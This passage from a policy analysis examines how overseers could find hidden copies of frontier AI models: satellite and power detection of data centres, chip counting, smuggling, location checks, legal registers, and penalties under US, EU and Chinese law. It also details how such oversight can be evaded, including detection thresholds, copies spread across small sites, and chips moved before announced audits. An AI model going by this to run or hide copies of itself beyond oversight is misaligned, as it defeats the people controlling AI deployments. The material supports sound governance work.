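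Baker and colleagues would also confine monitoring to operators with thousands of chips. This would keep inspectors out of universities and small companies. It also fits the limits of the technology, since a small deployment's power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. They think attestation and network taps might eventually be precise enough to track even small deployments of a frontier model. Until then, a single copy on two servers could go unnoticed in a data centre that the overseer already monitors.

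## Finding computing hardware that nobody declared

Even perfect accounting in the declared data centres would not reveal chips in a building the overseer doesn't know about. The overseer can search for such buildings using satellite images, electricity records and other outward signs. It can also count AI chips as they leave the factory and track each one to its destination to see whether any are missing.

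*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that the proposals focus more on controlling chips already under supervision than on finding hidden ones. A complete count of chips would stop new ones from reaching hidden sites, so the overseer would have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement began. If the count kept missing chips, the search would have to continue indefinitely.

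### What a data centre looks like from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is the easiest part of a data centre to recognise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps large AI data centres, looks for three features together: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse can be as big, but it has loading bays around its edges instead.

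Construction also reveals a site. Free satellite images, taken often but at low resolution, show when somebody clears land and puts up buildings. In the United States, operators also need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and local governments often publish these permits.

A site's cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power it uses. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated 210 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. Where Epoch AI could check its estimates of a site's power against another figure, they came to between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This is accurate enough to find a data centre but too rough to audit one, since 18 per cent of a 100-megawatt site's power would run about 18,000 H100s.

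Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller. The table adds to their results how many 16-chip copies of the trillion-parameter model each site could hold, and a last row for a single copy.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Copies | Cooling equipment outside | Chance of finding it, if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 6,250 | Very large plant | Good |
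| 10,000 | 10 MW | 625 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 62 | Air-cooled chillers | Poor |
| 100 | 100 kW | 6 | Ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |
| 16 | 20 kW | 1 | Nothing distinctive | Very poor |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it produces a lot of heat for its size. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or other cooling equipment that normally serves much bigger buildings. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

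Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents tend to use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its air-conditioning units resemble those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Some large sites are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, according to Epoch AI, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

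### How good the evidence is

The 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which detects data centres in satellite images of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four cases are too few to show that small sites are invisible, because a classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

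Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. If software wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, it would produce 1,000 false alarms in a country with a million buildings of the right size, and somebody would have to check each one.

Epoch AI's map gives an idea of what outsiders can find from public sources. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the mapped sites held 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The figures aren't quite comparable, because newer chips count for more in the second, but coverage has probably grown a lot.

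Most of the mapped sites are large. Epoch AI counts 96, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing power, or about 157 megawatts each on average. It says its coverage is weaker for sites under 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities.

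The owners of the sites these projects mapped weren't hiding them, and many announced them to the press. Epoch AI's coverage is therefore probably more complete than an overseer could achieve with the same methods against a company that was hiding its sites.

### Electricity records and network traffic

A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but demand in most commercial buildings falls when people go home. An electricity company could therefore search its records for large, steady loads that nobody can explain.

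Searching for undeclared hardware by its electricity use works best when there are few candidates. Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 megawatts. A hidden cluster using 0.1 megawatts would be one among millions of ordinary electricity customers, such as cold stores and telephone exchanges.

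Electricity companies hold the records of power use, so a foreign overseer would need the cooperation of the state it suspects. A site with its own generators wouldn't appear in the records. They are still a useful check on satellite images because the two methods fail for different reasons. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse from above may use far more power than a warehouse should.

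Network traffic is less promising. The distinctive traffic of a training cluster runs between its chips and doesn't leave the building. A cluster used only to answer questions does send out text, but at the rates worked out earlier, 1,000 chips would produce about 2 megabits per second, less than a household uses to stream a film in high definition.

### Underground and underwater sites

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think an overseer can't fully rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger one would be difficult.

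One possible hiding place is the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines which instruments could detect a site there with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

- **Heat.** Thermal cameras on satellites would probably find it only in shallow, calm water. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat until it disappeared among natural changes in temperature.
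- **Sound.** The site's transformers would hum at a steady pitch, but a listening device would have to come within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres. That generally means inside the suspect state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so the overseer would need a closer look to know what it had heard.
- **Construction and repairs.** Here the overseer's chances are much better. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the shipyards able to build the pressure vessels.

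Teague and colleagues conclude that a finished underwater site might escape detection completely, but that an overseer watching ships and shipyards would be more likely to discover it during construction or maintenance. They think underwater sites are a less likely choice than underground ones or ordinary industrial buildings, where repairs are easier and deliveries attract little attention.

The argument about maintenance applies mainly to training, in which one fault can interrupt thousands of chips. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Separate copies of a finished model don't depend on each other, so a broken server would stop only one of them, and repair ships would be a less reliable sign of hidden servers at sea. But somebody who wanted only a few dozen copies would be unlikely to put them at sea, because an ordinary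 building attracts so little notice.

Instruments that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors can help detect underground sites. They have to be close to the machinery, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

### Counting chips from the factory

Counting chips from the factories onward avoids the problem of finding small buildings, because the chips start out in only a few places. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips use. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

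In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the overseer records every new AI chip at the factory and follows it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. It presumes that any request to move a chip elsewhere should fail. At regular intervals it checks the balance:

chips missing = chips made − chips installed − chips in stock or in transit − chips destroyed

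If factories made 5 million chips in a year and their records missed even 0.1 per cent of them, 5,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough to run 312 copies. The overseer can cross-check the records against the supply of parts. An H100 contains five working stacks of memory, so if a packaging plant received 5.5 million stacks and reported making a million H100s, it would have to explain the other half a million stacks, enough for another 100,000 chips.

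Koopmanschap and Barten argue that counting chips, unlike searching for them, has no size threshold at which it suddenly stops working, because it tracks each chip individually. They also think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. As a last resort, governments could halt production altogether.

Few companies make these chips, so counting them is feasible, but a manufacturer may not know who its customers are. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If the allegation is right, TSMC would have known how many chips it had made but been wrong about where they were going.

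A count also needs the consent of every country with a relevant factory, including China for the AI chips it makes itself. It can't include chips that left the factory before it began.

### Chips with no traced owner

Public sources allow a rough count of existing chips. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to unidentified owners in China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a closer look would identify the owners of most of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size could run 62,500 copies.

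Epoch AI's later *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts five American companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity at 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These figures measure capacity instead of chips. If the trend continues, an overseer could cover most of the world's AI chips by dealing with a few firms.

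Many of the untraced chips probably belong to the dozens of smaller cloud companies or to government-backed projects, and most have not been deliberately hidden. Epoch AI estimates that government-backed projects made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. A regulator with the power to demand sales records would start with far fewer untraced chips than a researcher reading company accounts.

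A chip with a known owner could still be running a hidden copy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns a chip but not who uses it, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. If a developer ran a hidden copy on rented chips in a well-known data centre, these figures would include those chips only in the owner's total. The estimates for China also leave out smuggled chips, so some of those chips may be counted under a buyer in another country.

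### Smuggling

In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has a complete record of where exported chips end up. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to run 625 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

Nvidia now accepts that its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

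Smuggled chips matter even to an overseer with no interest in export controls. They no longer appear in their legal owners' records, so whoever holds them can run a copy without creating a gap in anyone's declared capacity.

### Checking where a chip is

*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a student note in a New York University law journal, divides location checks into three kinds. A chip can report its own position, an investigator can infer the position from the chip's place in the network, or a trusted server can measure how long the chip takes to reply.

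Delay is the hardest of these to fake because nothing travels faster than light. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond), and it has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Singapore times the reply from a chip that should also be there. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also delays replies from chips that are in the right place. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine nearby could answer in its place.

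The method has worked in demonstrations on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary that favours making such checks compulsory. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law) doubts that location checks would be reliable at scale and warns that the mechanism could give attackers a way in. It compares the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with a government back door, in which a researcher found a serious flaw.

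A location check shows that a chip is roughly where it should be, but not what it is running. If somebody steals a chip and keeps it offline, it will stop responding to these checks. The overseer then knows that the chip is missing, but has to go back to searching for it.

### American legislation

The United States is closer than ever to requiring such checks for exported chips, but the requirement was not yet law on 8 December 2026. As introduced in May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips.

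Later versions of the bill were looser. The one a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and lets the Commerce Department choose between mechanisms such as signals to a trusted server or periodic audits at the buyer's site, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that a periodic audit needn't be a surprise, and an operator who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) drafted in June would begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress.

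The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

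IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 1 December that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of its products. Nvidia is doing this voluntarily, and American export officials will be able to audit the results.

The act is one of three chip bills that legislators have tried to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the legislators needed on 3 December. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which would further restrict China's access to AI chips. *US House set to consider defense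 bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on it within the week.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes in full, it will be of limited use against hidden copies. The committee's version covers only chips that are exported, or transferred within a foreign country. It wouldn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, where the leading American developers do most of their work, so an American laboratory wouldn't have to report a second domestic cluster under it.

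### Fleets and single copies

A single copy draws one five-hundredth of the power at which satellite search becomes reliable. No plausible improvement in satellite images would make search reliable at that scale, because two servers in an office building don't change the building's exterior.

A search can still limit how many copies somebody runs in one place. A building that housed more than about 600 copies would stand out unless the operator took trouble to hide it. This affects the operators who need the most hardware, such as a company that wants to speed up its own AI research in secret, but hardly affects a thief who wants one working copy.

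However, the limit applies to each building, not to the total. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, so developers prefer to keep them together. But copies of a finished model can run separately, so a fleet of 600 could occupy many small, inconspicuous sites. Each site would add costs, deliveries and people who might reveal it.

Some proposed rules would cover groups of chips too small for a search to find. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would license or monitor hardware above a certain speed. At 10^15 operations a second per H100, two of these thresholds equal about 1,000 and 100 chips. The strictest, in a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is 16 H100s, the size of one copy in the example. An overseer could not enforce any of these thresholds by looking for buildings and would have to rely on the count of chips.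 To catch one missing copy among 20 million chips, that count would have to be right to within one chip in a million.

A search may also become less useful over time. The 10-megawatt limit is on power, so if chips do more work per watt or models need fewer chips, more copies will fit in a building that nobody notices.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq because they checked only what the state had declared. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its declared nuclear material. At Tuwaitha, the main research centre near Baghdad, inspectors counted the reactor fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no routine right to visit, and at sites it hadn't declared.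 Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare far more, including uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can go beyond the declared facilities, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force.

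An AI agreement could copy much of this. States could declare their chip factories and large purchases as well as their data centres, and inspectors could enter a suspicious building at a day's notice. A satellite image or an odd electricity bill would then only have to be enough to justify a visit.

In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. They can be counted one by one and have serial numbers, whereas a plant that processes uranium as powder or gas always has some error in measuring how much it holds. Many countries mine uranium, but very few companies can make a frontier AI chip. Chips also become outdated within years, while enriched uranium stays usable for longer than any treaty is likely to last.

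The parallel fails in other ways. Inspectors may find particles from uranium enrichment years later, but running a model leaves no residue in the room. Hidden uranium or chips are also missing from somewhere else, whereas anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can copy it without leaving a gap in any inventory.

The civilian uses of AI chips make inspection even harder. A secret enrichment plant is itself evidence of wrongdoing, but a room full of AI chips may belong to a hospital or a film studio, so an inspector who finds one still has to establish what the chips were doing. An operator given a day's notice could not discreetly remove 10,000 chips, but could erase the model from them in minutes.

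## Registers and disclosure duties

An inspector who finds a room full of AI chips, or a service whose answers match a known model, still has to establish whether the operator had permission to run that model there. The inspector needs a record made beforehand, such as a register. A disclosure duty requires a developer to report certain facts to an authority without being asked. Neither can show that no hidden copy exists, but both help determine whether running one is an offence.

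### What a register could list

A register could list models, the deployments in which they run, or the custodians who hold the weights.

| Entry | What an overseer could check with it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether a file or service found elsewhere matches a declared model | How many copies are running, and where |
| Deployment | Whether the operator declared a particular running system, and whether its controls match the declaration | Deployments that nobody declared |
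| Custodian | Who could have supplied a copy found elsewhere | People who took the weights without permission |

Suppose inspectors find a registered model running on 16 chips in an undisclosed rack. A list of models would show only that the model is known. A list of deployments would show that nobody had declared it at that site, which makes it a shadow copy. A list of custodians would identify whom to question.

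### Why nobody can prove a register of weights complete

A register of weights is complete if it lists every copy. An auditor can test whether a register of uranium or chips is complete by checking that the amounts balance, as in the chip count described earlier.

Checking every item on a register would not reveal that model weights had been copied, because copying a file leaves the original in place with the same hash.

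The auditor might instead ask for a log of each time the weights are copied. Many entries would be legitimate, because starting an instance means copying the weights from storage into the chips' memory. A developer that ran 5,000 instances and restarted each one weekly would make 260,000 such copies a year. Software could match these copies to instances and flag any that didn't match. However, the log covers only the machines that keep it, from the day they started keeping it. Once a copy reaches any other machine, its holder can make more copies there that the log doesn't record.

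A customer whose contract has ended can show that it erased the model file from its servers, but not that nobody copied it first. An idle copy needs no electricity and almost no space, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

A partial exception is a model trained inside a site whose outgoing data never exceeded 5 kilobits a second, a rate at which sending out a one-terabyte file would take about 51 years. An overseer who had watched that limit since training began, and who trusted the searches at the door, could be fairly sure that every copy was still inside. A commercial model hosted by several cloud companies can't meet this condition, so its overseer has to rely on things that nobody can duplicate for free, mainly the chips a running copy needs.

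### What an incomplete register is good for

The first use of a duty to declare clusters is to make an undeclared cluster an offence in itself. Without that duty, an overseer who finds a second cluster must show that the operator did something wrong with it. Customs law treats cash in a similar way. A traveller entering the European Union with €10,000 or more must declare it, and officers who find undeclared money can detain it without first proving that it came from crime.

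A register can also establish a reference version of a model. The fingerprints and tests of descent described earlier need a trustworthy original to compare with, and a developer under suspicion has a motive to supply the wrong one. If the developer deposited a hash when it registered the model, it couldn't later present a different file as the original. But a hash can't identify a rounded or retrained copy, so the regulator would also need the training records and the weights under seal, or at least a stored set of the model's answers.

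Finally, an overseer with a dated list of all the custodians who could release the weights would know whom to question first after a leak. When Mistral's model leaked in 2024, for example, the file came from an employee of a customer. The list would not include a thief who broke in from outside.

### A workable entry

An entry for an imaginary model might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
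| Hash of the weights | One 64-character code for each file |
| Custodians | The developer, two cloud companies, and 14 named staff who can release the file |
| Approved sites | Three data centres, with the largest number of chips the model may use at each |
| Controls | Output filter, full logging, human approval for autonomous tasks longer than a day |
| Permitted variants | 8-bit and 4-bit versions at all sites; one helpful-only version at one site, for safety research |
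| Change log | Dated and signed notes of every new site, custodian, variant or control |

An overseer can check the chip limits in the register using the accounting methods described earlier. If a site is allowed to use 8,000 chips for the model and its power readings imply that it is using 9,000, somebody has to explain the difference. The change log needs protection against later editing. Each entry can include the hash of the one before it, so anyone who rewrote an old entry would also have to rewrite all the later ones, which would then no longer match the regulator's copy.

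Variants are difficult to cover in a register. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems can change continuously, and that one assessed system may lead to several versions that develop separately. A training run also saves many intermediate files that nobody will use for work. Requiring the developer to register all of them would give the regulator too many entries to handle, but a developer allowed to decide which ones mattered could leave out the one it wanted to hide.

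Kwon and Casper discuss triggering duties once the total computation spent on running a model passes a threshold, which might help. A rule might require a register entry once a version had used 10,000 chip-hours, which a single copy on 16 chips would reach in 26 days. Kwon and Casper note that such a threshold is harder to game than a description of the system's purpose, but may not track risk. A copy that needed only one successful cyberattack might finish within a week. I would therefore add a second trigger for any version without refusals, however little it runs.

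### In-house copies under existing law

None of the laws compared here requires a developer to list its copies. They differ in how much a regulator learns about internal use.

The EU AI Act is the hardest to interpret. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. The duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the market, and the Act's definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes this as a structural gap, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

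Pistillo identifies a route around the gap. The Act also applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development doesn't qualify. The words "in the Union" may be a greater limitation, because an American company whose staff used a hidden copy only in California could argue that this route doesn't cover it.

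According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, by the law firm Weil, treats purely internal models as generally outside the Act but lists the same two conditions as exceptions. A copy that helps to build next year's commercial model could plausibly meet the first condition, though its developer would surely dispute that. Andrš (2026) begins *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* with OpenAI's admission that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, and warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt.

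This dispute is about unreleased models. A shadow copy usually duplicates a declared model that is already on the market, so the Act already covers the model and its provider. But the Act doesn't require providers to report each place where the model runs. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model crosses the 10^25 training threshold, and the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but the list has an entry for each model, not each copy. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer, because companies that sign it must describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing other models. A signatory that left out a secret research cluster would be filing an incomplete report.

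The Commission can also request information from AI providers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Huxiu reports that by the end of August the Commission had sent its first requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other suppliers.

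Kwon and Casper doubt the value of such powers, because a regulator must already know what to request and from whom. This is a serious problem when the developer is unknown, but less so otherwise, since the Commission could ask every large developer to list all the sites where its models run. A developer with a hidden copy would then have to disclose it or lie, and the Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

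American state laws explicitly mention internal use. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the law never defines the word. The summaries cover risks rather than listing systems, and the state receives no underlying data to check them against. A developer might even argue that it had nothing to summarise because it had never assessed the hidden copy.

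New York has copied most of these duties and added a register. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The developer must give its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but doesn't have to mention any models. The new office that keeps the register can decide what else the statement must contain and can consider further reporting rules, so it could probably ask for a list of deployments without a new law.

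Under the New York act, a developer must report the theft of weights within 72 hours only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore run a stolen model secretly for years without the developer having to report the theft.

Illinois goes further on checking. Its SB 315 requires developers to address the risks of internal use in their published safety frameworks and undergo annual independent audits, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The audits begin in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from developers' own documents to independent verification. An auditor who saw only the safety documents would probably miss a cluster that they left out, but might notice it if computing invoices were also available.

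The US federal government has no comparable law. The White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models on 1 August 2026 but has not published it. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to learn what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government describes the framework as a review of models before release, so there is no public sign that it covers copies a company keeps for itself.

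The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would do more than any of the state laws. The largest developers would have to hire licensed assessors, who would have access to staff and systems, cover internal use and report at least every six months. Developers would also have to report any theft of weights, even if no one was hurt. But the bill's register would collect the same company details as New York's. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

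China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in China rather than individual copies of a model. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exclude companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not require a filing for a purely in-house copy.

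Most other countries have few binding rules for AI developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law, and none outside the EU required model developers to carry out evaluations.

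### When the state runs the copy

These laws mostly do not apply to governments. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. Under New York's act, only an individual or a nongovernmental organisation can be a developer. The act also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act would.

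The second exclusion affects companies too. If the Pentagon ran extra instances of Claude on a classified network, New York could not require the Pentagon to report them, and Anthropic could leave any resulting risk out of its quarterly summary. The exclusion covers only lawful activity, but state officials would have difficulty judging whether an operation is lawful if they aren't allowed to know about it. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap slightly. A developer could delay publishing its report on a confidential national security deployment, but would still have to send it to an official at the Commerce Department, so at least one person outside the agency running the model would know about the deployment.

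Governments have a good reason to keep military sites off public registers, since a list of the places where an army runs its AI would help an enemy choose targets. A legislature's intelligence committee could still hold the list in confidence. Rival states could each write a full declaration, keep it secret, and give the other only its cryptographic hash. If a dispute arose later, a state could reveal its declaration and use the hash to prove that the text had not changed. This would commit each state to its declaration without disclosing any sites, but it would not detect undeclared sites, and a state with something to hide could refuse to reveal its declaration.

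Only a treaty can oblige a state to declare its own copies to other states. The 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while keeping existing AI applications available. They would check compliance by tracking chips and verifying how the chips are used, down to clusters of 16 H100s. Such an agreement could hardly work unless governments declared military and intelligence clusters too, because an exempt cluster could be used for whatever the treaty forbade.

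The draft relies on declarations of hardware. This suits the problem because an overseer can check whether all chips are accounted for, but can't do the same for files. An undeclared cluster would be a breach whatever it ran. But a state could still run a forbidden copy on a declared cluster that was allowed to serve other models, unless inspectors could also check what ran there.

A false declaration can help inspectors even when it doesn't prevent cheating, because it gives them specific statements to disprove. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors kept finding discrepancies, and Syria amended its declaration repeatedly over the following years. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, partly because it had failed to declare everything. Unlike model weights, chemicals leave residues, which helped inspectors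 disprove Syria's statements.

### The case against registration

A register cannot detect unsanctioned copies by itself, because honest developers will register and cheats won't. But it makes the cheats easier to find by identifying the services that have permission. In the earlier example, a regulator screens 1,000 services with a test that flags 95 per cent of true copies and 2 per cent of other services. Suppose 30 of the services run the registered model with permission and one runs it without. The test would flag about 49 services. If the regulator first removed the 30 declared services, it would have about 20 flags to investigate, with the same chance of catching the hidden copy.

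A duty to register also means that anyone hiding a cluster must ask other people to keep quiet about a false statement. An engineer who sets up an unregistered cluster today may be doing nothing illegal. If a manager had to sign a statement that the register was complete, the engineer and anyone else who had seen the cluster would know that the statement was false.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, which already track their computing closely because it is expensive. The burden is in keeping entries current, and it would grow quickly if the rules covered every experimental version. New York divides the cost of running its office among the large developers.

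Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a list of sites and of people who can release the weights would be very useful to a thief. New York exempts the reports on internal use from its public records law and limits which officials may read them, and Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle comparable secrets. But governments do lose data, and in 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. A cautious regulator might hold only the hashes and leave the list of names in a sealed file at the developer's premises, which inspectors could open if they had cause.

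Registration could also favour established companies, which can afford compliance staff and get to know the regulator. The White House framework has already drawn this complaint. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials previewed the framework to selected companies, largely excluding smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations have asked for its publication. These organisations object mainly to secret rules, which a published register would avoid.

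Lawmakers usually protect small companies with a size threshold. New York sets its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These thresholds also exclude most of the thieves, customers and small laboratories that might hold a copy. A rule aimed at shadow copies would have to cover anyone who runs a registered model above a certain scale, whatever their revenue. It would also need to exempt published weights, which anyone may download.

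### Whether the penalties could deter a large company

A company that cares only about money will hide a copy if the expected gain exceeds the expected fine:

hide the copy if G > p × F

G is the gain from the hidden copy, p is the chance that the authorities discover it, and F is the fine. In this example, the company has $50 billion in annual revenue, hides the copy for a year and faces a 10 per cent chance of discovery. For the two states, the table assumes that a court treats each of the year's four summaries as a separate violation.

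| Law | Largest fine | Share of revenue | Gain that would outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $4 million | 0.008% | $0.4 million |
| New York | $10 million | 0.02% | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $365 million | 0.73% | $36.5 million |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | $150 million |

California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York caps them at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois has the same limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million for each day a violation continued. New York's separate penalty for failing to join its register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

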